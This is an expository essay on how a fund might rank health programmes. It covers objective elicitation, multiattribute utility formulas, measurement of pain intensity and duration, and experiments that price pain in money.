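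In the third study, 28 first-year students who were interviewing for summer internships completed a similar task about those internships. They had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, and the researchers encouraged them to ask other people for ideas. They still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked (7.9 out of 14.8). On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed at 7.4.

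People could have ticked items because they sounded sensible, not because they had cared about them beforehand. To check how carefully students in the third study were answering, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, about mentoring other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9, so the students weren't approving of everything. Laziness doesn't explain the results well either, since students in the first study who listed fewer objectives did not recognise more of them afterwards. But the master lists do contain overlapping items. The internship list has separate entries for improving one's résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company. A student who wrote down only one of these could seem to have forgotten the others, although she was free to match one idea to several items. The figure of one half therefore depends partly on how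 finely the researchers divided the list. It is harder to explain in this way why many people miss something they consider very important.

The students listed their own objectives for decisions they knew well. The fund's staff have to list what matters to strangers, so they should expect to do worse. Bond, Carlson and Keeney later found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when researchers either gave them categories to think about or warned them directly that objectives were missing (*Improving the generation of decision objectives*, 2010). The staff could use headings such as body, mind, relationships and freedom, and assume that their first list is about half complete. They could also ask the patients what matters to them.

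### What makes a feature ethically relevant

People care about many things that a fund has no reason to count, so a longer list of features isn't always better. A feature is ethically relevant if a difference in that feature alone can make one outcome better than another. Days of severe pain meet this test on almost any view, but the number of painkillers sold in a town doesn't, however well it tracks pain. Whether features between these extremes are relevant depends on whose standards the fund applies.

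One answer is that a feature matters to the extent that the people affected care about it. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued against this in "Preference and Urgency" (1975). He imagined a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that the man's claim to help with the monument is as strong as his claim to help with getting enough food would be, even if both required the same sacrifice from others. On this view, what we owe one another depends on how urgent people's interests are by a standard that doesn't simply follow their own preferences. One explanation Scanlon considered is that such a standard gives people with very different tastes a basis for argument that they can all accept.

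His example is a problem for ranking by suffering as well as by preference. The man might be more distressed by having no monument than by being hungry. If the fund counts all distress alike, it should then pay for the monument. Its staff can accept this or record hunger as a separate feature. A hedonist would reply that the distress is just as bad for the man whatever causes it. This is a good reply about how his life is going, but a weaker one about what other people should pay for.

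Amartya Sen approached the problem by asking which information a moral principle takes into account. Any principle excludes some facts as irrelevant, so anyone who applies it must judge two choices alike if they differ only in those facts. In "Utilitarianism and Welfarism" (1979), Sen described a hungry person with a utility of 4 and a well-fed person with a utility of 10. If the well-fed person has to give the hungry person some food, the hungry person's utility rises to 7 and the well-fed person's falls to 8. Now suppose that no food changes hands, but the hungry person is a sadist and gets to torture the other, which results in the same utilities. Someone who looks only at utilities must approve of both changes or of neither. Most people approve of sharing the food and condemn the torture, so they must be using information other than utilities.

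The staff can use Sen's argument to check their list by looking for two outcomes that score the same on every feature but that they would still rank differently. Suppose two versions of the pain clinic relieve pain equally well, but one asks for patients' consent and the other drugs them without asking. If the staff think the first is better, their list is missing consent or something related to it. A strict hedonist who has ruled out hidden effects on people's feelings will say that nothing is missing. The test can't prove her wrong, but it shows that she is committed to calling the two versions equally good.

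In *Valuing health*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2010) thinks that health services can, as a reasonable simplification, describe each health state by just two features, the feelings that come with it and the limits it puts on what people can do. He objects that existing measures are based, without argument, on the assumption that the value of a health state is a matter of preferences or well-being. A person judges a health state in relation to the activities and goals she has already chosen, but Hausman thinks a public body should consider the whole range of important activities, because it is concerned with leaving people a wide choice of lives as well as with their success in the lives they choose.

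To put numbers on these pairs of features, Hausman would ask groups of people to discuss them and say which pair more seriously limits the good lives and objectives open to the population. The groups would not be saying which pair they would prefer for themselves, because a preference takes into account everything a person cares about. Analysts could then use these judgments to infer a value for each health state in the existing systems. If the results roughly matched the current values, the results would justify those values. If not, the health service would have an argument for revising its view of which treatments are cost-effective.

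The fund's columns for suffering and abilities correspond closely to Hausman's two features. Years of life have to be counted separately, because Hausman assigns a value to being in a state, which doesn't determine how long anyone stays in it.

In *Calculating QALYs*, MacKay asks whether any such measure is acceptable to liberals who think that officials must be able to justify their policies to every citizen. A policy meets this requirement only if each citizen has sufficient reason to endorse it, whether or not she actually does. MacKay argues that measures based on experienced utility fail because they presuppose that the good life is the pleasant life, which people can reasonably deny. Many value running marathons or raising children, although these bring little sensory pleasure and a good deal of stress and discomfort. Measures based on preferences also fail if they are justified by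 the claim that getting what one wants is what makes life go well. Someone raised on Woody Allen films might long to live in New York, move there, and be no better off because of the noise and the cost.

MacKay examines the later version of Hausman's proposal, in which the second feature is "pathological" suffering, which excludes discomfort like the marathon runner's. He thinks citizens have sufficient reason to accept the two features, at least as a general principle, but he doubts that anyone can turn them into numbers without relying on controversial ideas about the good life. To say whether deafness limits people more than being unable to walk, for instance, a group has to decide how much music and conversation matter compared with hiking and dancing. MacKay adds that preference-based measures could be justified as a fair procedure for settling disagreements between citizens, rather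 than by a theory of well-being, and he considers them a legitimate second best.

This objection applies more strongly to Hausman's weights than to his choice of features. People who disagree about music and hiking can still agree that a health service should record what patients can do and how much they suffer. The requirement applies to public officials, who use coercion or act on behalf of everyone. A private fund has more freedom and may adopt hedonism if its donors know. For a public health service, suffering and activity limitation are easier to defend to people with different outlooks than pleasure or satisfied preferences, but the service still has to find an acceptable way to weigh them.

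### When a weighted sum can represent utility

Once the staff have a list, the simplest way to combine its features is an additive score. They give each feature a utility function of its own, running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and add up the results using weights w₁, w₂ and so on:

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

In this formula, a gain in one feature is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Two conditions justify it, one for ranking outcomes that are certain and the other for ranking gambles.

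For outcomes that are certain, the condition is preferential independence. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, says a pair of features meets this condition if someone's preferences between combinations of the two don't depend on the levels at which the other features are fixed. Pain and sight would fail this test if a woman would choose relief from pain over the return of her sight when she had a week to live, but would choose sight if she had forty years. If there are at least three features, every pair passes, and some technical conditions such as continuity hold, some additive score will rank all certain outcomes correctly.

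For gambles, an additive score requires a stronger condition called additive independence. It holds if someone cares only about how likely each level of each feature is, and not about which levels occur together. Suppose a man faces one of two coin tosses. In the first, heads leaves him able to see and free of pain, while tails leaves him blind and in severe pain. In the second, heads leaves him blind but free of pain, while tails leaves him able to see but in severe pain. Both tosses give him a 50 percent chance of blindness and a 50 percent chance of severe pain, so an additive score rates them equally. But many people would choose the second to be sure of not ending up both blind and in pain.

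The same condition matters to a fund even when nothing is uncertain. Consider two villages of 100 people. In one, 50 people are both blind and in pain, and the other 50 have neither problem. In the other, 50 people are only blind and 50 are only in pain. If the staff score the villages by their totals for blindness and pain, both get the same score. Anyone who thinks it is worse for misfortunes to fall on the same people needs a different formula.

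Keeney gives one that requires no more information than the additive score. It applies when the person's preferences satisfy a condition he calls utility independence. With all other features fixed, her preferences between gambles on one feature must not depend on the levels of the others. If there are three or more features, it is enough that one of them passes this test and that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. Her utility function must then be either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form for three features is

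1 + cu = (1 + cw₁u₁)(1 + cw₂u₂)(1 + cw₃u₃)

The constant c measures how the features interact. The weights determine c, because u must equal 1 when every feature is at its best. If the weights add up to 1, the features don't interact and the function is additive. Otherwise, c is negative if the weights add up to more than 1 and positive if they add up to less.

Two features are enough to show what this means. Suppose the man gives freedom from pain and good sight a weight of 0.6 each. Solving 1 + c = (1 + 0.6c)² gives c = −5/9, and the formula becomes

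u = 0.6u₁ + 0.6u₂ − 0.2u₁u₂

The coin toss that gives him both goods or neither has an expected utility of 0.5, and the toss that gives him exactly one good has 0.6, so he prefers the second. If his weights were 0.4 each, c would be 1.25 and the last term would be + 0.2u₁u₂. He would then prefer the first, perhaps because he thinks sight is of little use to someone in agony.

Ordinary people can answer the questions these tests require. Keeney describes working with a nurse with no formal scientific training who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The two features were the blood that doctors requested but the hospital didn't have, and the blood that expired unused. He confirmed that her preferences met the independence conditions, then fitted a utility function that seemed to represent them reasonably well. Keeney also thinks the additive and multiplicative forms can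 be good approximations even when the conditions don't hold exactly.

Feelings are difficult to fit into the additive form. *Mind the gap* compares how doctors and patients weigh the features of treatments for prostate cancer. Its method required features that don't affect one another's value. The paper reports that this was easier to achieve by describing treatments, since a treatment's expected effectiveness and side effects are typically fixed, and that most features of how a patient feels, such as mood and pain, are not independent in this way.

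### Where the sum breaks down

The value of extra years of life depends on their quality, so a score that adds years and quality as separate features can't be correct in every case, whatever weights it uses. Five more years at a quality of 0.9 add 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 QALYs. Five more years at a quality of −0.2, which is worse than being dead, add 5 × (−0.2) = −1 QALY. The additive score would give the five years the same credit in both cases.

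The multiplicative form doesn't solve this problem. It lets an extra year be worth more in a good life than in a bad one, but under Keeney's limits on the constants (each weight lies between 0 and 1, and c is above −1), an extra year can never be harmful. He suggests analysts can use different functions for different regions, which here would mean one for lives worth living and another for lives worse than death. A simpler solution is to multiply years by quality first and enter the result as a single feature. When the staff gave vaccination 9 points for years of life, they assumed that those years would be worth living. That is probably true for most children who survive measles, but the staff should check it for any programme that prolongs life in severe pain.

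The value of extra money also seems to depend on health. If a fund considering cash grants adds points for income to points for health, it treats an extra hundred dollars as equally valuable to a sick person and a healthy one. It isn't obvious which of them the money would help more, because illness makes some purchases, such as travel, less valuable and others, such as prepared meals, more valuable. In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a person's number of chronic diseases lowers the value of a little extra consumption by 10 to 25 percent, compared with its value to the same person with no chronic disease.

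In a draft of the paper, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2009) explain the method. They write utility as

U = γ₀S + (1 + γ₁S)u(C)

where S is sickness and C is consumption. The first term lets sickness make life worse by a fixed amount, which an additive score can handle. The γ₁ in the second term changes the value of consumption itself, and unless it is zero, the sum fails. To estimate it, they used a survey that followed older Americans over several years, and asked whether falling ill lowered utility more for people with higher permanent incomes. If it did, money must have been doing less for people once they were ill. To take an invented case, suppose illness lowers a rich person's utility from 90 to 75 and a poor person's from 70 to 60. The advantage of being rich then shrinks from 20 points to 15, a fall of 25 percent.

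They had no direct measure of utility, so they used as a proxy whether people agreed that they had been happy much of the time during the past week. Random errors in the answers would only make the estimate less precise, but errors would bias it if they varied with health differently for richer and poorer people. For example, rich people who fell ill might become readier to call themselves unhappy than poor people who felt just as bad. Other methods have given different answers. The draft mentions one study of how people spend their savings, which found that consumption becomes more valuable in poor health. It also mentions several surveys about hypothetical health risks, whose results range from no effect on the value of consumption to a fall of more than 90 percent.

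The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that health and money interact, and weaker evidence about how much. It also covers only people with medical insurance and no earnings from work, and concerns spending on things other than medical care. It doesn't suggest that an uninsured patient who needs an operation has less use for money than a healthy person. But even a modest interaction can matter. In one of the draft's illustrative calculations, a 10 percent fall in the value of consumption lowers the ideal insurance coverage of medical costs from 82 to 73 percent.

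### Scoring the three programmes

Suppose the fund's staff have checked their list and found no serious interactions. They use the kind of questions analysts ask to elicit weights, and settle on 0.4 for suffering and 0.3 each for abilities and years of life. They then multiply each programme's scores by these weights and add up the results.

| Programme | Suffering × 0.4 | Abilities × 0.3 | Years × 0.3 | Total |
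|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Pain clinic | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Cataract surgery | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 4.2 |

Vaccination comes first, whereas the pain clinic came first when ranked by suffering alone. If the additive score is right, a fund that looked only at suffering would choose the wrong programme, but it would lose just 0.1 points out of 10, which is less than the staff can reliably measure. If they had given the clinic 4 points for abilities instead of 3, its total would be 5.1 and it would rank above vaccination.

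The choice of formula can reverse the result too. Suppose the staff keep the weights in the same 4:3:3 proportions but agree with the man who preferred to be sure of one good thing. If c is −0.5, the weights must be about 0.49, 0.37 and 0.37. The multiplicative formula, with its results multiplied by 10 to match the table, then gives the pain clinic 5.58, vaccination 5.54 and surgery 4.85. The clinic is back in first place, although the scores and the features' relative weights are the same.

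## Measuring suffering and setting its price against other goods

The fund's staff gave the pain clinic 9 points for the suffering it removes and gave suffering a weight of 0.4. To defend that score and that weight, they need a way to measure how much a patient suffers and a rate at which to trade suffering against abilities and years of life.

### Intensity times duration

The simplest measure multiplies how bad an experience feels by how long it lasts, then adds up the results for everyone affected. It goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 listed seven "circumstances" to consider when estimating a pleasure or a pain. The measure uses intensity, duration and extent, which is the number of people affected. The other four are certainty (how likely the feeling is), propinquity (how soon it will come), fecundity (whether feelings of the same kind will follow) and purity (whether it will not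 be followed by feelings of the opposite kind).

Suppose a patient must have either one hour of pain that she rates 9 out of 10 or ten hours that she rates 2. If we multiply intensity by hours, the one hour scores 9 and the ten hours score 20, so the ten hours are worse. But if badness rises with the square of intensity, the one hour scores 81 and the ten hours score 10 × 4 = 40, so the one hour is worse.

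| How badness rises with the rating | One hour at 9 | Ten hours at 2 | Hours at 2 that are as bad as one hour at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 9 | 20 | 4.5 |
| With the square | 81 | 40 | about 20 |
| With the cube | 729 | 80 | about 91 |

A modest curve is enough to change the answer. The two options are equally bad when the exponent is about 1.53, and the hour at 9 is worse at any higher exponent.

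The product also treats every hour at a given intensity alike, whether the hours come together or weeks apart. Health economists have found that some people would accept a severe condition for a while but would rather die than live with it beyond some maximum time. This seems to show that the tenth year is worse than the first, but the reason might be that the condition becomes more intense because it never stops. In that case the product still works if people rate their pain as it happens, as Kahneman's colonoscopy patients did, and the analyst doesn't apply the first day's rating to all ten years.

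### Three positions on severe suffering

If the simple product is correct, badness is linear in intensity, so lowering someone's pain by one point for an hour does the same good anywhere on the scale. The fund would do as much good by taking nine people from 1 to 0 as by taking one person from 9 to 0.

The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld thinks the urgency of preventing suffering rises faster than its intensity. He would rather have far more than four hours of fairly intense suffering than one hour of suffering four times as intense. The fund could still add up suffering on this view, but it would first have to convert each intensity into a measure of badness, for example by squaring it. Errors about severe pain would then matter more. If a nurse records 9 for a patient whose pain is 8, the linear total for that hour is 12.5 percent too high, and the squared total is 27 percent too high.

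Others, such as the writer Magnus Vinding, think that preventing even one case of extreme suffering is more important than preventing any number of mild ones. On this view, the fund would compare programmes by the extreme suffering they prevent and consider milder suffering only to break ties, rather than combine both in a single total. Since exact ties almost never happen, milder suffering would hardly ever affect a decision. The fund would also have to draw a line between extreme and milder suffering, and one second of pain just above it would outweigh a century of pain just below it. And if a headache tablet had even a one in a billion chance of causing agony, no number of cured headaches could justify selling it.

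A defender of this position can say that the line isn't arbitrary, because bearable pain really is different from unbearable pain. Many people feel that agony is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, but this feeling may come partly from the limits of imagination. People can vividly picture a minute of agony but not ten thousand years of a mild ache, and they tend to give too little weight to durations they can't grasp. This is a good reason to doubt the judgment that no amount of mild pain could outweigh agony, though it doesn't show that badness is linear.

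Evidence from people in pain mostly suggests that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity rating. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, who work on farm animals for the Welfare Footprint Project, looked for studies of people who had recently felt the pains they were judging, and found very few. In one, women in labour or just after it preferred two hours of pain at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and 18 hours at 1 to two hours at 9. Multiplying intensity by duration makes the options in each pair equal, so the women were treating severe pain as worse than a linear view allows. Another study asked patients to judge pains described in words. In the curves fitted to its data, "excruciating" pain was about 62 times as distressing as "just noticeable" pain for patients recovering from operations, and about 19 times as distressing for patients with cancer.

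A commenter on their article objected that these results may reflect how people use the rating scale rather than how bad pain is. A woman in labour might think of the step from 9 to 10 as much larger than the step from 1 to 2. Badness could then be proportional to the pain she feels while rising more and more steeply with her ratings. This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the studies in support of Mayerfeld, whose claim is about suffering itself. It matters less for the fund. If the staff collect ratings from 0 to 10, they need to know how badness rises with the ratings, whichever explanation is right.

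### Keeping severe suffering separate

The Welfare Footprint Project avoids choosing a curve by separately reporting how long animals spend in each of four classes of pain. Annoying pain is the mildest. Hurtful pain keeps an animal from functioning at its best. Disabling pain causes continuous distress and takes priority over most of what the animal would otherwise do. Excruciating pain is so extreme that the animal would not normally tolerate even a few seconds of it. The project calls the result "Cumulative Pain". These are some of its estimates for chickens raised for meat and their parents.

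| Source of pain | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical stunning set to limit damage to the carcass | 68 seconds | 156 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Lameness in fast-growing chickens | 9.3 days | 2.2 days | none |
| Chronic hunger in breeding birds | 174 days | 82 days | none |

Chronic hunger is worse than lameness under any weights, because the birds spend longer in both classes of pain. Comparing lameness with stunning requires a judgment about weights, but only a rough one. Even if Hurtful pain counts for nothing, stunning is the worse problem only if Excruciating pain is at least 2,800 times as bad as Disabling pain. If Hurtful pain counts as much as Disabling pain, the threshold rises to about 14,000. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest calculating thresholds like these and then asking whether anyone could justify weights that high. Someone who thinks extreme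 suffering always comes first will still give priority to stunning, but people who disagree about whether the right ratio is 10 or 1,000 can agree that lameness is the worse problem.

They use an invented animal that spends ten minutes in each of four classes of pain to show how much a single total would conceal. If Excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as Disabling pain, the forty minutes equal between 1.8 and 167 hours of Disabling pain. Over 90 percent of the total comes from Excruciating pain, so a small error in measuring how long it lasts would change the total more than a large error in timing the other classes.

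Another commenter on the article still wanted a single number, because campaigners and donors can't easily use a finding that a reform increases one class of pain and reduces three others, and because if the experts won't choose weights, people who know less will. Schuck-Paim and colleagues replied that they can defend their estimates of time but not any particular weights, and that poorly supported weights would make the rest of their work less credible. That seems right for a published estimate, but someone who has to choose between two reforms still needs at least a threshold.

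*From Ethics to Action*, a chapter of Jonathan Leighton's 2023 book on preventing suffering, proposes similar measures for people. Leighton starts from the suffering-adjusted life year, which a *Lancet* commission on pain relief proposed in 2018. It is modelled on the disability-adjusted life year, a standard measure of the burden of disease that adds years lost to early death to years lived in poor health. Since the dead don't suffer, Leighton would drop the years lost to death and count only Years Lived with Suffering, weighted by intensity. He would also report Years Lived with Severe Suffering (about 7 out of 10 and above) and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering (about 9 and above), using days for the latter so that short episodes are visible.

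Leighton objects that existing measures can miss agony that comes in bouts. The weight for a disease is an average, so a condition that leaves people able to function most of the time gets a low one, however terrible the attacks are. He thinks no formula can adequately combine mild, moderate and severe suffering, so he wants separate figures. But his thresholds, like the fund's count of days at 7 or above, miss any improvement that doesn't cross the cutoff.

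### Comparing one person's rating with another's

All of these measures rely on ratings. *Measuring pain and nociception*, a review of methods, warns that pain ratings only rank pain from less to more. A patient who says 8 is in more pain than when she said 4, but not necessarily twice as much, and the step from 4 to 5 may not equal the step from 7 to 8. Comparing two patients is even harder because people may use the same rating for different amounts of pain. The economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer, quoted in Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?*, says that "one person's three might be another's five".

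Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defend such numbers against some economists' conclusion that they are close to meaningless. They find that the lower people score their feelings about a home, a partner or a job, the more likely they are to leave, and that this link is roughly linear. A single number for feelings also predicts these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about the person. Kaiser and Oswald admit that nobody knows how people produce such predictive scores without a true scale to refer to.

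Their results are good evidence that ratings contain information about feelings, and that differences in how people use the scale don't obscure it in large groups. They give less support to comparisons between particular people, or between groups with different habits. Suppose patients in one town learned as children not to complain, and rate as 5 the same pain that patients in the next town would rate as 7. A fund that treats whoever reports the most pain will favor the second town, and collecting more ratings won't correct the mistake.

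### Asking for money instead of a number

In *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Garagnani, Schweinhardt, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the problem by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for feeling the same pain again. They reasoned that people find it hard to say what "6 out of 10" means but already know what ten francs will buy.

Three trials in Zurich included 330 healthy volunteers, each of whom received one painful stimulus on the forearm. In one trial, 109 people received either a stronger or a weaker electric shock. In another, 115 people felt a plate heated to either 50°C or 48°C for five seconds. In the last, all 106 people felt 50°C heat, but half had first been given an anaesthetic cream and the other half a placebo cream that looked the same. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had which cream.

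The volunteers rated the pain on three standard scales, including the familiar one from 0 to 10. They then made a series of choices between 10 Swiss francs with no more pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. If someone refused the pain for 17.50 francs but accepted it for 20, the researchers recorded a price of 20 − 10 = 10 francs. They asked these questions in two ways, once as a list and once one at a time in random order. At the end, a computer picked one of each volunteer's choices and the researchers carried it out, so people had a reason to answer honestly. (Lancaster University's press release calls the willingness to accept money "theoretical", but in the laboratory the money and the pain were real.)

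The table shows each group's average on the standard number scale, rescaled to 0–100, and the average price from the list of choices.

| Trial | Rating with less pain | Rating with more pain | Price with less pain | Price with more pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 49 | 59 | 5.6 francs | 16.4 francs |
| Heat | 39 | 54 | 4.5 francs | 18.1 francs |
| Anaesthetic or placebo cream | 67 | 56 | 5.2 francs | 20.7 francs |

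The prices separated the groups far better than the ratings did. The effect size, which compares the gap between two groups with the spread of answers within them, was between 1.71 and 1.84 for the list of choices in all three trials. For the standard scales, it was between 0.18 and 0.57 in the first two trials. In the trial of the creams, people with the anaesthetic reported more pain on the standard scales than people with the placebo. The researchers suspect that expectations caused this reversal. About 96 percent of the people with the anaesthetic thought they had the placebo, perhaps because they expected a real anaesthetic to remove the pain completely, and they may have exaggerated their ratings as a result.

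This makes the method promising for testing painkillers, where researchers assign people to groups at random and want to know which group hurts less. It is less clear whether the prices measure how much people suffered. Two degrees of extra heat raised the average rating by about a third and quadrupled the average price, and the experiment doesn't show which increase is closer to the change in what people felt. Prices and ratings were also only weakly correlated, at 0.18 in the shock trial, 0.32 in the heat trial and −0.15 in the trial of the creams.

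People also agreed surprisingly closely on the price. In the placebo group, every price people chose from the list was between 15 and 30 francs, although their ratings ran from 5 to 100. Money may give people a common scale, but everyone chose from the same sums, which may have suggested a reasonable answer.

Even perfectly accurate prices would not make suffering comparable between rich and poor people. If a student and a banker feel the same pain, the student may accept 10 francs to feel it again while the banker wants 100. Anyone who took the prices as amounts of suffering would wrongly conclude that the banker suffered ten times as much. The example of the billionaire and the coat raised the same problem. Garagnani and colleagues found that income made no difference to their results, but most of their volunteers were students, and many had no income.

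### How analysts price pain

Garagnani and colleagues used money to measure pain. The fund also needs to know how much pain relief is worth compared with other things, which analysts usually ask about in one of three ways.

In a standard gamble, an interviewer asks a patient to imagine ten more years in severe pain. She can accept this, or she can take a treatment that will either give her ten years of full health or kill her immediately. The interviewer varies the chance of success until the patient finds the two options equally attractive. If that happens at an 85 percent chance, her life in pain has a utility of 0.85, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method applied to health, so the answer again depends partly on how much she dislikes risk.

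A time trade-off avoids the gamble. The interviewer asks how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in pain. If the patient says eight, a year in pain is worth 0.8 of a healthy year, and a year's relief is worth 0.2. At that rate, five years of relief are worth one year of healthy life, so the fund can compare its pain clinic with vaccination. However, the method assumes that the patient would give up the same share of any lifespan. Someone who wants to see her children grow up may refuse to give up any of the next ten years but be willing to give up five of the last thirty.

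The third method is to ask for a price, either the most a person would pay to avoid the pain or the least she would accept to endure it. The two prices for the same pain can be far apart because her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe two studies that asked patients to trade time for relief. Patients with low back pain valued relief from severe pain about 12 times as highly as relief from mild pain. In the study of chronic pain, the results depended on how the researchers asked. On a paper test, patients' answers put the loss from mild, moderate and severe pain at 0.04, 0.14 and 0.26 of full health. In face-to-face interviews, the figures were 0.16, 0.26 and 0.27. A year of severe pain was therefore as bad as 6.5 years of mild pain on the paper test, but only about 1.7 years in the interviews. The interview figures for moderate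 and severe pain were also nearly equal, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that badness rises ever more steeply as pain intensifies. Patients in both studies were judging everything that came with their pain, including lost work and sleep, so their answers don't measure only how the pain felt.

### How recent pain and ready cash change the price

All three methods assume that people have a fairly stable rate at which they would trade pain for something else. Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption with an auction in *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*. They gave volunteers electric shocks of different strengths. After feeling a shock, a volunteer could bid some of the money they had just given her to avoid more shocks like it. In this kind of auction, a bid determines whether someone buys but not how much she pays, so she has no reason to bid more or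 less than the relief is worth to her.

The volunteers offered more to avoid a medium shock when their other recent shocks had been weak than when they had been strong. They also offered more when they had more cash to spend at that moment, but their overall wealth made no such difference. Vlaev and colleagues concluded that people have no stable scale for valuing pain against money. They thought the bids fit economic models of habit, in which people judge what they get against what they are used to.

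The effect of recent shocks could still be consistent with a stable price for suffering. A medium shock may feel worse after a run of weak ones, in which case people were paying more to avoid more suffering. This doesn't explain the effect of cash. A little extra cash doesn't make a shock hurt more, and if the volunteers' total wealth didn't change what they would pay, it is hard to see why a small sum should have made relief more valuable to them.

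Slimani, Rainville and Roy (2021), in *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making*, found a similar effect when people were selling instead of buying. They offered 90 volunteers money to accept electric shocks that ranged from barely painful to the most each person could tolerate. The offers were evenly spaced from nothing to $5 for one group and from nothing to $10 for another. A third group also had offers of up to $5, but spaced exponentially. The researchers defined the price of each strength of shock as the sum at which a volunteer would accept it half the time. People who saw offers of up to $10 wanted more money for the same pain than people who saw offers of up to $5.

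This is a reason for caution about the prices from Zurich. Everyone saw the same range of sums, which could have made their prices similar without making them right. If Garagnani and colleagues had offered twice as much, the prices might well have been higher. The comparison between their groups would still be valid, since both groups saw the same sums, but a fund could not take 18 francs as the value of avoiding five seconds at 50°C.

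Slimani and colleagues also reported that the price of pain rises quadratically with its intensity. If so, reducing someone's pain by one point is worth more when the pain is severe, which would support squaring the ratings in the example of the hour at 9. The journal eLife published three reviews of the preprint that make this finding look much less secure. One reviewer pointed out that the researchers knew how strong the shocks were but had not measured how much they hurt during the experiment, and had not shown pain ratings for all 90 volunteers.

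Suppose shocks at levels 1, 2 and 3 cause 1, 4 and 9 units of pain, and a volunteer always wants 50 cents per unit of pain. She will ask for $0.50, $2 and $4.50. Her prices rise with the square of the shock level, although they are exactly proportional to the pain she feels.

Another reviewer questioned the statistics. The researchers had compared a straight line, a quadratic curve and a cubic curve using a score that is lower, and so better, for closer fits and simpler models. The quadratic curve scored 58, 60 and 57 in the three groups, and the straight line scored 60, 60 and 59. The reviewer asked whether anyone could conclude much from such small differences. The published version, *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making* (2022), still describes the value of pain as a curve. This result and the evidence from women in labour cast doubt on a linear view of the ratings, but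 they don't show whether the fund should use a square, a cube or something gentler.

The price people put on pain also depends on whose pain it is and what the alternative is. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, volunteers in 63 pairs could bid money to reduce pain for themselves or for another person. On average they bid 8.1 units for themselves, 9.3 for a romantic partner and 9.5 for a stranger. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes an experiment in which 55 students felt a mild shock, and 76 percent said they would pay not to feel it again. Each student then spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave the same shock. Twenty-five of them pressed it, and the result held up when the researchers looked only at those who had said they would pay. For the students who said they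 would pay and then pressed the button, the stated willingness to pay was a poor guide to what they chose minutes later. However, a mild shock is very different from severe pain, and some students may simply have been curious.

### Choosing a weight when the price moves

A fixed weight of 0.4 gives every point of suffering the same value, regardless of who suffers or how severely. The staff can correct for severity by converting ratings into badness before they apply the weight. If they square the ratings, a programme that takes patients from 9 to 8 removes 17 units of badness an hour, and one that takes them from 2 to 1 removes 3. They would have to choose the curve partly by judgment and should say so, just as they should when they decide how much happiness outweighs suffering.

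They can't correct for context in the same way, because no one context is obviously the right one. A hedonist might say this doesn't matter, since a shock is as bad as it feels, and if people bid differently for the same feeling, their bids are wrong. She may well be right, but without those bids the fund would lose its main evidence about the weight. Experience can show how bad a pain feels, but someone still has to decide how many years of life are worth giving up to avoid it.

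Fairness is still a good reason to use one weight throughout. If the staff took a new price from each group of patients, they would value relief less for people with little cash in hand, and for people who had recently been in agony, since those people would offer less to avoid a moderate pain. A single weight treats all of them alike. But that doesn't mean 0.4 is a fact about suffering that better surveys would confirm.

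The staff can also work out how much the weight on suffering would have to change to alter their decision. Vaccination only narrowly beat the pain clinic with weights in the proportions 4:3:3, and the two programmes tie at 7:5:5. That is an increase of only 5 percent in the weight of suffering relative to each of the other features, from 1.33 to 1.4. In the study of chronic pain, the loss from mild pain was four times as large in interviews as on paper, so no survey is likely to measure the weight precisely enough to choose between vaccination and the clinic. The staff can be more confident in choosing vaccination over cataract surgery, because vaccination wins whatever weight they give to suffering, as long as abilities and years of life have equal weights.

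## Testing whether less suffering goes with higher utility

The fund's staff now have a measure of suffering and a weight for it. They still need to find out whether outcomes with less suffering tend to have higher utility, by comparing suffering with another measure of how well people's lives are going.

### What a test needs

A test needs a measure of suffering, a separate measure of utility, and a range of outcomes like the ones the fund will choose between. Utility is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe overall value. Researchers use substitutes, such as people's choices, their mood from moment to moment, or their life satisfaction (usually a rating of how satisfied they are with their lives overall). If ranking outcomes by suffering gives a different order from ranking them by one of these substitutes, either suffering or the substitute may be a poor guide to utility.

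Vianna and Rangel (2026), in *Como medir o invisível?*, explain what makes a good proxy with a story about pizza. When an international crisis keeps staff at the Pentagon working late, nearby pizzerias supposedly get more orders, so someone who can't observe how serious a crisis is could count pizzas instead. With suffering as the proxy and utility as the target, their equation becomes

U = a + bS + dX + V

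Here U is utility, S is suffering, X is some other feature, such as years of life, and V is the part of utility that neither S nor X predicts. For suffering to be a good proxy, b must be well away from zero (relevance). X must not help predict utility once we know S, so d must be zero (conditional sufficiency). And a, b and d must stay roughly the same over time (stability). Vianna and Rangel add a fourth condition for people who use a proxy to explain something else. For example, if a study uses pizza orders as a proxy for a crisis to explain defence companies' share prices, the orders must not affect the prices directly.

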